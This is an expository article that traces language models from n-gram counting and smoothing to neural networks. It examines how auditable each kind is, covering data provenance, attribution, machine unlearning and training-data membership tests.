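# Auditing language models: what counting made traceable, and how far neural models can regain it

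## How language models moved from counting to neural networks

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by computing these probabilities, drawing the next piece according to them, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Auditing a language model means checking where an output came from and what would have changed it. The way to do this depends on how the model computes its probabilities. For most of the field's history, engineers got them by counting word sequences in a large body of text. Since roughly the mid-2010s, they have mostly trained neural networks instead.

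A language model predicts *tokens*. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or, in most current systems, a fragment of a word, so an unfamiliar surname is split into familiar pieces. A *corpus* is the collection of text from which a model gets its numbers. The *context* is the sequence of tokens before a given position, and the *next-token probability* is the probability of a particular token at that position, given the context.

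### Counting word sequences

The obvious way to estimate a next-token probability is to look up how often the context occurs in the corpus, and how often the word in question comes right after it:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context} + \text{word})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}$$

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. The chapter also uses a real corpus of 9,332 sentences from users of a restaurant information system in Berkeley. There, "want" occurs 927 times and "want to" 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. Multiplying such probabilities for each word in a sentence gives the probability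 of the whole sentence.

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model applies the formula with only the last n − 1 tokens as context. To predict the word after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a trigram model (n = 3) uses only "so beautifully". Limiting the context this way keeps it short enough to count, but is false as a description of language, where a word can depend on something pages back.

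The mathematics goes back to Andrei Markov, who in 1913 sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and computed how likely a vowel was given the one or two letters before it. Claude Shannon applied the idea to English words in 1948. From 1956 on, Noam Chomsky argued that such models could never fully account for what people know about grammar, and many linguists ignored statistical modelling for decades. Engineers revived it in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University independently built n-gram models into speech recognisers. There, the models help determine that a speaker said "back soonish" and not "bassoon dish".

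The IBM group also gave the field its standard score, *perplexity*. Take a test text of N tokens from outside the corpus, compute the probability that the model assigns to all of it, and normalise for length:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over three colours has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence of those colours. If it gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is 1.89. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured a perplexity of 962 with no context, 170 with one word of context and 109 with two. Perplexities are comparable only when the test text and vocabulary are the same.

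### Contexts that never occurred

Those three numbers improve as the context gets longer, but text does not repeat itself enough for counting to work with much longer contexts. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows 7 × 10¹⁷ different 4-grams. Almost none of these appear in the works, and many of the missing ones are perfectly good English. Only six different tokens follow "It cannot be" in the works, so a pure 4-gram model of Shakespeare can never continue the phrase with any other. A larger corpus helps, but people keep writing new sentences, and each extra token of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary.

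If the context occurs in the training text but the word never follows it, the formula estimates the word's probability as zero. A single zero makes the probability of the entire test text zero and its perplexity infinite. If the context never occurs, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate.

*Smoothing* takes a little probability from sequences that occur in the corpus and gives it to sequences that do not. The crudest version adds one to every count. On the restaurant corpus, this lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because most of the 1,446 words in the vocabulary never follow "want" and each now gets some of the probability. Better methods estimate the probability of an unseen sequence from a shorter context, for which there are more data.

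*Backoff* does this by dropping the earliest token of the context whenever the full sequence is missing, and trying again. Slava Katz's version of 1987 has a recursive form, which Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (2013), set out roughly like this, with c for the context and c′ for the context without its first token:

$$P(w \mid c) = \begin{cases} P^{*}(w \mid c) & \text{if the sequence } c\,w \text{ occurs in the corpus} \\ b(c)\, P(w \mid c') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

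Here P* is the ratio of counts with a small discount. The discount is necessary because "am" and "do" already take up all the probability after "I" in the three-sentence corpus (two thirds and one third), so any positive probability for "like" would push the total above 1. In Katz's method, the weight b(c) scales the shorter-context estimates so that they add up to exactly the probability freed by the discount.

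Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney changed what the shorter contexts count. "Francisco" may be a common word in a corpus and still appear almost only after "San". Its raw frequency is then a poor guide to how likely it is after some unfamiliar word, and the number of *different* words that precede it is a better one. In the form that became standard, the model also adds the shorter-context estimate every time, whether or not the full sequence occurs:

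$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{a(c\,w) - D}{\sum_x a(c\,x)} + b(c)\, P(w \mid c')$$

For the longest n-grams, *a* is the plain count. For shorter ones, it is the number of distinct tokens that come before the sequence. The discount *D* is zero for a sequence that never occurs, and otherwise takes one of three values, depending on whether *a* is one, two, or at least three.

In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (1996), Chen and Goodman showed how the ranking of smoothing methods depends on n and on the size and type of the corpus. Joshua Goodman reports in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) that in their later, fuller comparison, interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing, or a minor variation on it, beat every other method.

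### How far counting went

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) dates the first era of large language models to 2005. That year, Franz Och of Google showed a workshop audience that the quality of the company's translation system improved by about the same amount each time Google doubled the training text for the system's language model, the component that judges whether a candidate translation reads like the target language.

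*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The largest held 300 billion n-grams, with n no higher than 5. Kneser-Ney smoothing required too much computation at that scale. According to Heafield and colleagues, estimating such a model on 31 billion words had occupied 400 machines for two days. For the largest corpora, the Google team used a simpler method that they named Stupid Backoff. It divides the raw counts as usual, but when a sequence is missing, it drops the earliest token and multiplies the shorter sequence's score by a fixed factor, for which 0.4 worked well. The scores do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities, but they are sufficient for a translation system that only has to rank candidates.

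Academic groups caught up some years later. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, built a full Kneser-Ney 5-gram model from 975 billion tokens of web text. It contains 2.6 billion distinct single tokens, 61.9 billion distinct trigrams and 263.7 billion distinct 5-grams, and occupies 5.6 terabytes. (Google had published counts from a trillion tokens in 2006, but left out every n-gram that appeared fewer than 40 times, which makes them unsuitable for Kneser-Ney smoothing.)

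Hardly anyone went much beyond n = 5, partly because of storage. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimated that a complete 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and that the size grows almost exponentially with n. Their own system doesn't use such tables, so it has no limit on n. Longer tables also improved predictions surprisingly little. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) released a shared corpus of about 0.8 billion training words. Their Kneser-Ney 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6 on it. When *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) extended n to 8 on the same data, Kneser-Ney improved only to 62.9, and Katz smoothing got worse. This is probably because long sequences from the test text occur so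 seldom in the corpus that the model keeps falling back on short ones.

### Letting similar words share evidence

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) traced part of the problem to the fact that counting treats words as unrelated strings, so "cat" is as different from "dog" as it is from "bedroom". If the corpus contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", a reader would take this as some evidence that "A dog was running in a room" is also a plausible sentence. An n-gram model learns almost nothing about the second sentence from the first, because the only word they share is "in".

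To fix this, they represented each word by a list of numbers, 30 to 100 in the experiments, which they called a feature vector and most people now call an *embedding*. Words that play similar roles should end up with similar lists. The network computes its probabilities as a smooth function of these numbers, so a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the probabilities. Raising the probability of the cat sentence therefore also raises that of the dog sentence and of every other combination of near-equivalent words.

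A prediction works as follows. The network looks up the embeddings of the last n − 1 words and joins them into one long list x. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary,

$$y = b + Wx + U \tanh(d + Hx)$$

and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, an operation called softmax. The entries of b, W, U, d and H, together with the embeddings, are the model's *parameters*: numbers that start out random or near zero and that training adjusts.

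Training goes through the corpus one position at a time. At each position the network predicts the next word, and the training program then moves all the parameters (θ) a small distance in the direction that makes the word that actually came next more probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial \log P(\text{next word} \mid \text{context})}{\partial \theta}$$

The learning rate ε sets the size of this *gradient step*, and Bengio's team started it at 0.001. A step raises the score of the correct word and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to the probability it had received. It also changes the embeddings of only the words in the context. The embeddings of "cat" and "dog" become more alike without anyone specifying that the words are similar, because similar adjustments to both repeatedly improve the model's predictions.

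The model is also compact. With a vocabulary of 17,964 words, five words of context, 100 numbers per word and 60 hidden units, it has about 11.9 million parameters, compared with more than 10²⁵ possible 6-grams. The parameter count grows linearly with n, not exponentially like the number of possible n-grams.

On the Brown corpus, with only 800,000 words of training text, the best n-gram model had a test perplexity of 312 and the best neural set-up 252, so the n-gram figure was about 24% higher. That n-gram model was a strong baseline that sorted words into 500 classes and counted the classes, which let similar words share evidence. On 14 million words of Associated Press news the gap shrank to about 8%, though the network got only five passes through the data, which took three weeks on 40 processors. On both corpora, the best neural set-up averaged the network's probabilities with those of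 an ordinary trigram model. The two kinds of model tended to make errors in different places, and mixing them always helped.

### Why neural models won

In the Brown experiments, the network also improved when it got four words of context instead of two, while the n-gram models did not. This ability to use more context turned out to matter most. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) isolated the effect with an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. An LSTM can normally draw on everything it has read, but the experimenters limited it to the previous n − 1 words, like an n-gram model, and tested it on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The counting results in the table come from the 2014 skip-gram paper.

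| Perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark | n = 5 | n = 6 | n = 7 | n = 8 | n = 9 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, Katz smoothing | 79.9 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | – | – |
| Counting, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 67.6 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 62.9 | – | – |
| LSTM with context cut to n − 1 words | 70 | – | – | – | 54 | 49 |

With four words of context and most of a billion words to count, Kneser-Ney is slightly better than the network. The network's whole advantage comes from longer contexts. This fits Bengio's argument that sharing evidence between similar words helps when exact matches are scarce, as they were for every context in the small Brown corpus and are for a twelve-word context in almost any corpus. Networks with no cut-off on context length and far more parameters did better still. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) cites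 a perplexity of 30.0 for a single large LSTM with a billion parameters, less than half the Kneser-Ney 5-gram figure.

The amount of computation they needed had held neural networks back. An n-gram model can look up one word's probability without scoring the rest of the vocabulary, but Bengio's network had to score all 17,964 words at every position, and this scoring took up 99.7% of its computation. Hardware suited to this arithmetic removed the obstacle. According to Saphra and colleagues, neural translation then abruptly ended a decade of steady growth for count-based systems. Google's count-based translator was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired.

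Current language models use the *transformer*, a design in which each position can draw directly on every earlier position in a context of many thousands of tokens. They have billions of parameters, compared with millions in Bengio's model. Saphra and colleagues point out that the 2 trillion tokens used in 2007 are comparable to the training sets of recent large models.

The first and longest stage of building such a model is *pretraining*, which still follows the method Bengio's team used: predict the next token, take a gradient step, and repeat across the corpus. A pretrained model continues text in the manner of its corpus, so it may not answer a question it is given. Developers therefore add *post-training*, which further adjusts the same parameters using other material, such as sample conversations, automatic scores for the model's outputs, or human judgements of which of two answers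 is better. Saphra and colleagues warn that carelessly collected human judgements tend to reward superficial features of an answer.

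## What could be checked in a counting model, and what neural training removed

Neural networks won comparisons based on perplexity, which measures only how well a model predicts, so those comparisons left out what became harder to check. A model's *auditability* is the degree to which an outsider who has the records can audit it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets a strict test for a single claim. Before anyone gives a verdict, someone must specify what the claim covers, which obtainable records would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. Zhao writes about AI agents that send emails and use tools, but the test also suits language models. Claims about a count-based model's probabilities pass it easily, because the corpus is the record and the rule is dividing one count by another.

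### Six properties, one example

Suppose "add a pinch of" occurs 100 times in a corpus and "salt" follows it 30 times. Without smoothing, a count-based model gives "salt" a probability of 30/100 = 0.30 in this context. One document, a recipe book, contains 10 of the 100 occurrences, and "salt" follows 5 of those.

An auditor with the corpus can list all 100 places and name the document that contains each one. This list is the *provenance* of the counts. Because the count of 30 is a sum over documents, the probability also *splits into contributions*. The recipe book supplies 5/100 = 0.05 of it, and the other documents together supply 0.25.

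The auditor can also *recompute the probability without the book*, exactly, as 25/90 = 0.278. The drop is only 0.022, less than half of the book's contribution of 0.05, because taking out the book also takes out ten occurrences of the context. In general, let a word follow a context k times out of n, and let one document hold k_d of the continuations and n_d of the contexts. Removing the document then lowers the probability by

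$$\frac{k}{n} - \frac{k-k_d}{n-n_d} = \frac{n_d}{n-n_d}\left(\frac{k_d}{n_d} - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

So the effect of removing the document depends on how far its own rate (5 in 10) differs from the rate in the whole corpus (30 in 100). A book with "salt" 3 times out of 10 would contribute 0.03, yet the probability would stay at 0.30 without it. A book with "salt" 0 times out of 10 would contribute nothing, yet removing it would raise the probability to 30/90 = 0.333. Even in the simplest model, a document's contribution to a probability is different from the effect of removing that document.

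*Exact deletion* applies to the whole model, unlike recomputation, which concerns a single probability. The developer subtracts every count that the document added, leaving exactly the model that training without the document would have produced. For a 5-gram model and a document of 1,000 tokens, this takes a little under 5,000 subtractions, one for each run of one to five tokens.

The counts also show how much evidence supports each probability. Ratios of 3 in 10 and 30,000 in 100,000 both give 0.30, but the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.14 for the first and 0.0014 for the second. This formula assumes that the occurrences are independent. If 80 of 100 occurrences are copies of one web page, the evidence is much weaker than it looks, and an auditor would find this out by tracing the occurrences to their sources. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* gives an example of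 weak evidence. If "party on" occurs 20 times and one of those is "party on Stan Chen's birthday", the ratio gives "Stan" a probability of 1/20 after "party on", which is far too high.

Finally, a complete table of counts can show that a phrase is absent. If the table has no entry for "add a pinch of gravel", those words do not occur in that order anywhere in the text the developer counted, though the same idea may appear in other words.

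### What counting never gave

All six properties are about the corpus, which can itself be full of rubbish. In the web pages from which Buck and colleagues built their 5-gram model, the line "Unblock User" appeared 712 million times and "April 2010" 45 million times. They deleted repeated lines before counting, which removed about 80% of the English text. Without this step, every count would have been just as traceable, but many of the probabilities would have described website templates. A high count means that people or machines wrote something often, which doesn't make it true.

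Counts also don't explain the patterns they record. The ratio of 30 to 100 completely explains why the model outputs 0.30, but not why cooks add salt.

Provenance, too, can be traced only if someone has kept the text or the positions of the sequences in it. Google released neither with the web counts that Franz and Brants announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006). A reader can see that "serve as the initial" occurs 5,331 times, but not which pages it came from or how many occurrences each page contributed. The table also leaves out five-word sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times, so a missing sequence may have occurred as many as 39 times.

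### Auditable and interpretable are different things

*Interpretability* is the extent to which people can directly understand a model's internals. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) considers a strict version, in which a model is transparent only if a person can contemplate all of it at once. By that standard, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A large count table falls far short of the standard. The model that Buck's team built has over 500 billion entries, which would take about 16,000 years to read at one per second. However, anyone with the corpus can check any entry.

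Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Can AI be Auditable?* They define auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated independently and systematically against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. They add that both qualities help an audit.

A model's behaviour can also be fairly easy to describe without being traceable. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 training snapshots of neural language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the frequency of the word, its 5-gram probability, and the similarity in meaning between the word and its context. After the earliest training steps, these always explained at least half of the variance,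 and in some models up to 98% at the peak. So neural models' predictions remain quite similar to those of a counting model. But the fit was about as good when the counts came from a corpus that the model had not trained on, so this kind of description cannot identify the training corpus, let alone a document within it.

### Smoothing and pruning already blur the picture

The clean arithmetic of the recipe book belongs to the raw ratio, which working systems hardly ever used. Take interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing with a single discount of 0.75. Suppose that 40 different words follow "add a pinch of" somewhere in the corpus, and that the estimate for "salt" from the shorter context "a pinch of" is 0.10. The probability becomes

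$$\frac{30 - 0.75}{100} + \frac{0.75 \times 40}{100} \times 0.10 = 0.2925 + 0.0300 = 0.3225$$

The second term depends on every word that followed the context, and on passages that lack the word "add". If two of the 40 words follow the context only in the recipe book, and the shorter-context estimate stays the same, removing the book gives 24.25/90 + (0.75 × 38/90) × 0.10 = 0.301. The recomputation is still exact, but it takes more bookkeeping.

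The split into contributions is affected more, because for shorter contexts Kneser-Ney counts distinct preceding tokens rather than occurrences. Suppose "with a pinch of salt" occurs in two novels and nowhere else. Removing either novel leaves the number of distinct tokens that precede "a pinch of salt" unchanged, but removing both lowers it by one. The effects of removing each novel alone therefore don't add up to the effect of removing both.

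Discounts spread influence further still. Katz smoothing treats a sequence seen r times as if it had occurred

$$(r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

times, where n_r is the number of different sequences that occur exactly r times in the whole corpus. Every document that contains a rare sequence therefore slightly changes the probability of other rare sequences, whatever their subject. In Kneser-Ney smoothing, developers may tune the discount on held-out text, and then some influence comes from outside the corpus altogether. All this influence passes through a handful of numbers, though, and a developer who has the texts can recompute each of them.

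Pruning does more permanent damage. Stolcke's *Entropy-based Pruning of Backoff Language Models* describes how to shrink a backoff model by dropping every n-gram whose removal would raise perplexity by less than a chosen threshold. The method cut a speech recogniser's 4-gram model to 26% of its size with no increase in recognition errors, and perplexity on test text rose only from 163.0 to 172.3. Dropping an n-gram also changes the backoff weight of its context, which changes the probability of every word the model estimates by backing off from that context. The method uses only numbers stored in the model, so an engineer can prune a model without the corpus. After pruning, an n-gram's absence from the model no longer proves that it was absent from the corpus, and a developer cannot remove a document by subtracting its counts, because some of the counts are gone. To delete the document exactly,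 the developer has to recount the corpus without it and prune again.

### Why generalising by similarity spreads credit

Smoothing spreads credit as a side effect. There is a more general argument that any model which generalises from similar passages, as neural networks do, has to spread it. It goes like this:

1. Most long contexts in new text never occur in the corpus, so there is no count for them.
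2. To predict well in such a context, a model must use passages that are worded differently.
3. Many passages resemble the context to some degree and none of them is uniquely the right one, so a model that responds smoothly to similarity draws on all of them.
4. The model learns from the same corpus which words are similar, so it also draws on passages that share no words with the case in hand.
5. How a passage changes the model depends on what the model has already learned from other passages, so the effects are not separate amounts that add up.

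If all five are true, the credit for a prediction spreads over many passages and has no exact division among them.

In an example from *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a corpus has sentences about adopting a dog, a puppy and a kitten from a shelter, but none about adopting a cat. If a network with similar embeddings for the four words gives "cat" a sensible probability, all three sentences contributed to that probability.

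The cat and dog sentences from Bengio and colleagues show how widely one sentence's influence can spread. Six of the seven words in "The cat is walking in the bedroom" have a near-equivalent in the dog sentence, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Each of the 64 gets support from all the others that occur in the corpus.

The claim about learned similarity is the least obvious, but the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) illustrate it with a small example. The training text contains the word pairs "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups". A neural model can still give "three groups" a reasonable probability, because "teams" follows both "three" and "four", which pushes the two number words close together. Without "four teams", nothing in the remaining text suggests that "three" is like "four", and the support for "three groups" disappears.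 A search for the words "three" and "groups" would not find "four teams", because the two pairs have no word in common.

The fifth premise is the difference between adding counts and taking gradient steps. A count table C is a sum over documents, and a trained network's parameters are also the result of a long addition:

$$C = \sum_{d} C_d \qquad\qquad \theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(\theta_{t-1}, x_t)$$

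Here g is the gradient for the training example x_t. A document adds the same counts, C_d, to the count table whatever else is in the corpus, but the update from a training example depends on θ_{t−1}, the parameters just before that update, and therefore on every earlier example. If a developer subtracts one example's update, the example's influence on all the later updates remains.

There are several objections, and some of them succeed in part.

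Count-based models have also generalised by similarity. If a model sorts words into classes, it can estimate the probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" as the probability of *any* day after "party on", multiplied by the share of "Tuesday" among all mentions of days. "Party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" then support "party on Tuesday", and an auditor can list every passage involved. Spreading credit across similar phrases therefore does not by itself make it untraceable. However, an algorithm usually forms the classes from the corpus, so the similarities are still learned, and deleting a document could in principle move a word into another class.

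Each training step in Bengio's network generally adjusts all the parameters shared across contexts, though many change only by minute amounts. These make up 10.1 million of the network's 11.9 million parameters, or 85%. The other 1.8 million or so are embeddings, most of which a given step does not change.

The most serious objection comes from Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, who use a theorem that splits part of a network exactly. Write φ(x) for the list of numbers that the network computes from context x just before its output layer. If training has settled at a point where the gradient is zero, and the developer penalises large weights with strength γ, then the score of word v in context x is

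$$\text{score}(v \mid x) = \frac{1}{2N\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\mathbb{1}[y_i = v] - p(v \mid x_i)\big)\; \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$$

This closely resembles counting. Each of the N training positions adds to the score if the next word there, y_i, was v, and subtracts from it otherwise. Its weight grows with the network's prediction error there and with the similarity between its context and the present one. For the word "hens", only ten training positions had a large weight, and five of them favoured the word. Subtracting those five terms from the output weights raised the average loss on passages where "hens" comes next from 0.24 to 16.73, which corresponds to a fall in the word's typical probability from about 79% to less than one in ten million.

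The formula takes φ as given, but φ is learned from all the training data. Li's team trained a network of 117 million parameters on 2.37 million positions, of which 54% had a large weight for at least one word. They then retrained the whole network on those positions alone. Its test loss rose from 5.08 to 6.57, compared with 5.47 for a random selection of the same size. The positions that seemed unimportant in the output layer had evidently helped train the rest of the network.

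Generalising from similar passages therefore requires a model to spread credit for a prediction across them, but not to lose track of that credit. Neural models lose track of it because they learn the similarities and the predictions together, in parameters that all passages share. Useful estimates are still possible. Influence functions, for example, approximate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

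### The six properties in a neural network

Neural training removed the *provenance* of individual predictions. A developer may have a log of which document the network saw at which step, but the parameters do not link back to the training data by default, according to the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). *DebugLM* (2026) tries to train this link into the model. A special token before the user's prompt makes the model output a tag naming the data source behind its answer. Each tag stands for an entire data source, because giving every training example its own identifier would be computationally prohibitive and, according to the paper, at odds with how language models learn. The network predicts the tags, so they can be wrong.

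The *split into contributions* survives in a weaker form, which applies only to the output layer with the rest of the network held fixed. The *amount of evidence* is no longer visible, because a network can give "salt" a probability of 0.30 whether it trained on the context 100,000 times or never.

A neural model has no zeros that could prove a word sequence was absent from its training data, because softmax gives every word a positive probability in every context. Smoothing does the same in a count-based model, but an auditor can still look up the zero in the underlying table. A complete count table gives a yes or no, whereas an outsider auditing a network has to infer from statistical evidence whether a document was in the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes an auditor who sees only the probabilities that the model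 gives to tokens, not its parameters or any record of which documents the developer used. One signal is the document's perplexity. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the least predictable tokens. If the model gives even these relatively high probabilities, it was probably trained on the text. If a company has further trained a public model on private data, the auditor can also compare the probabilities before and after that training.

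*Recomputation without a document* is still possible in principle, but it takes a new training run instead of one division. One run may not be enough, because training does not repeat exactly. Bengio's team let many processors update the same parameters at once, and the processors sometimes overwrote parts of each other's updates. Today, a developer can fix the random choices, but different hardware still rounds numbers slightly differently. The probability without the recipe book therefore varies between runs, and a shift of 0.022 could be hard to distinguish from that variation without retraining several times both with and without the book.

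*Exact deletion* is costly for the same reason. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) defines it as producing a model with the same distribution as one retrained from scratch on the remaining data, and calls it largely impractical at scale. Existing methods either work only for simple models or divide the data into shards. With shards, the developer trains a separate network on each one, combines their predictions, and retrains only the network whose shard held the document. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", acknowledges that retraining a frontier model without some of its data is often prohibitively expensive, and that the original pipeline or provenance records may no longer exist. It argues that exact deletion is still a distinct goal, and that developers who achieve something weaker, such as a model that no longer reveals the text, should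 say so. This seems right, because a model can stop reproducing a document while many of its other predictions still depend on it.

Substitutes for retraining that need less compute run into a problem, because each training step depends on earlier ones. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers methods that use only gradients on the data to be forgotten. What these methods produce depends on the order of the training stages, so a method that ignores this order cannot match retraining in every case. This is a practical problem, since current models go through pretraining and then one or more stages of post-training. Count tables don't have it, because counts add up to the same total in any order.

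Neural training also removed a check that more computing power would not restore. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a developer could prove to a sceptical verifier that a network had never trained on a certain document. Suppose the developer hands over a log of every training step, and the verifier repeats the steps. Each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore search for a batch without the document that produces nearly the same step, and log that batch instead. Because hardware differences cause small discrepancies that the verifier has to accept, the substitution can go undetected. The paper concludes that a developer can make an auditable claim only about its procedure, namely that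 it ran a particular deletion algorithm under outside scrutiny. With a counting model, a verifier who has the remaining documents can count them again and require an exact match with the developer's table.

### Losses from secrecy and losses from the network

Some of this difficulty comes from secrecy about training data rather than from the use of a neural network. Hohensinner and colleagues note that major developers keep the origins of their training data secret for commercial reasons. A count-based model built from a secret corpus would be hard to audit too. The table separates the two causes by comparing a published count table whose corpus is secret with a neural network whose corpus and training code are public.

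| Property | Complete count table, secret corpus | Neural network, public corpus and code |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Lost | Lost for the prediction, though anyone can search the corpus |
| Split into contributions | Lost | Exact only for the output layer |
| Recomputation without a document | Easy for someone who has the document and knows that the developer counted it | Costly, and noisy |
| Exact deletion | Easy for the developer; the document's owner can check it by comparing the old and new tables | Costly, and the weights cannot prove it |
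| Amount of evidence | Visible | Lost for the prediction, though exact matches in the corpus are countable |
| A zero proves absence | Yes | Not from the output, but a corpus search can prove it |

For most commercial chatbots, both causes apply. Publishing the corpus would let outsiders confirm that a sequence is absent, count exact matches and, if they can afford it, retrain the model. It would not show them how much each document contributed to a prediction. Some designs therefore keep part of the evidence outside the weights, either in a store of examples from which a developer can delete entries or in a count table. *The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) feeds such a table into a transformer. Publishing only the weights, as developers of open-weight models do, restores none of the six properties, but it lets an auditor compute the token probabilities that tests such as Min-K% require.

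## Three meanings of the source of an output

An auditor who asks for the source of an output may want to know where the same words occur, which training data caused the model to produce them, or which documents support its claims. People use "attribution" for all three, but the answers can be entirely different documents. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish *contributive attribution*, which identifies the training data that caused an output, from *corroborative attribution*, which identifies documents that support it.

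### Defining the relations

Each relation is between a document and a chosen part of the output, which may be a single clause of a long answer. In the example that Worledge's team uses throughout, someone asks a model for the moon's diameter and the model outputs "3,475 kilometers".

*Occurrence* means that the document contains the stretch of output word for word. Worledge's team lists exact match as one form of corroboration, alongside paraphrase and logical entailment. It works better as a separate relation, because a writer can quote a sentence to deny it.

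*Support* means that the claim follows from the document. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test for this by asking whether a typical reader would accept the sentence "According to this document, …" with the claim filled in. The claim first has to make sense on its own, so "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A biography that gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this claim, even if it doesn't contain the words "25 years old". The test doesn't involve the model, so the document need not be in the training data, and the same documents would support the same answer from a different model.

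*Cause* is a comparison between the actual model, trained on the data D, and a model trained on the same data without the document s. One version measures the change in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the output y after the input x:

$$\text{contribution of } s = L_{D \setminus s}(y \mid x) - L_{D}(y \mid x)$$

The other version compares the two models' answers and counts the document as a cause if the original claim no longer follows from the new answer. The document is a cause if the model trained without it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model answers "3,475,000 meters", which only rewords the claim. A document can easily shift the loss without changing the answer, so an auditor should say which version they mean.

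Some accusations involve both a match with a document and that document's influence on the output. To show that a model memorised and reproduced a document, Worledge's team suggests looking for one that matches the output exactly and had a large influence on it.

### Where matching and causing come apart

In a count-based model, the passages that match the context are the ones that determine the probability. In the recipe example, the 100 passages that contain "add a pinch of" fix the unsmoothed probability of "salt" at 0.30. A developer could add or delete any amount of text that lacks the phrase and it would stay at 0.30. What matters is a match with the context, though, and not with the output. An auditor who searches for "add a pinch of salt" finds 30 passages and misses the 70 in which another word follows, and without those 70 the probability would be 1. (Smoothing widens the set to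 passages that match a shorter context.)

Even in a model based on counts, a sentence can contribute to an output without supporting it. "It is a myth that the moon is made of cheese" raises the probability of "cheese" after "the moon is made of" exactly as much as a sentence asserting that the moon is made of cheese.

A neural model can reproduce a text that does not appear verbatim in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token sequences that a model completed word for word when given the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data, and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. The team checked a random sample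 of these and found near-duplicates of each in the data. When they instead deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models still completed about 1%, and a larger share of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

A training document that matches an output may also have had little effect on it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool in *OLMoTrace* that finds verbatim matches between a model's output and its 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. They chose exact matching on the heuristic that documents containing a match are likely to have influenced the output, but they warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. Experiments are needed to determine how often the relations pick out the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution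 Methods* (2026) reports that different families of attribution methods capture only partly aligned notions of influence.

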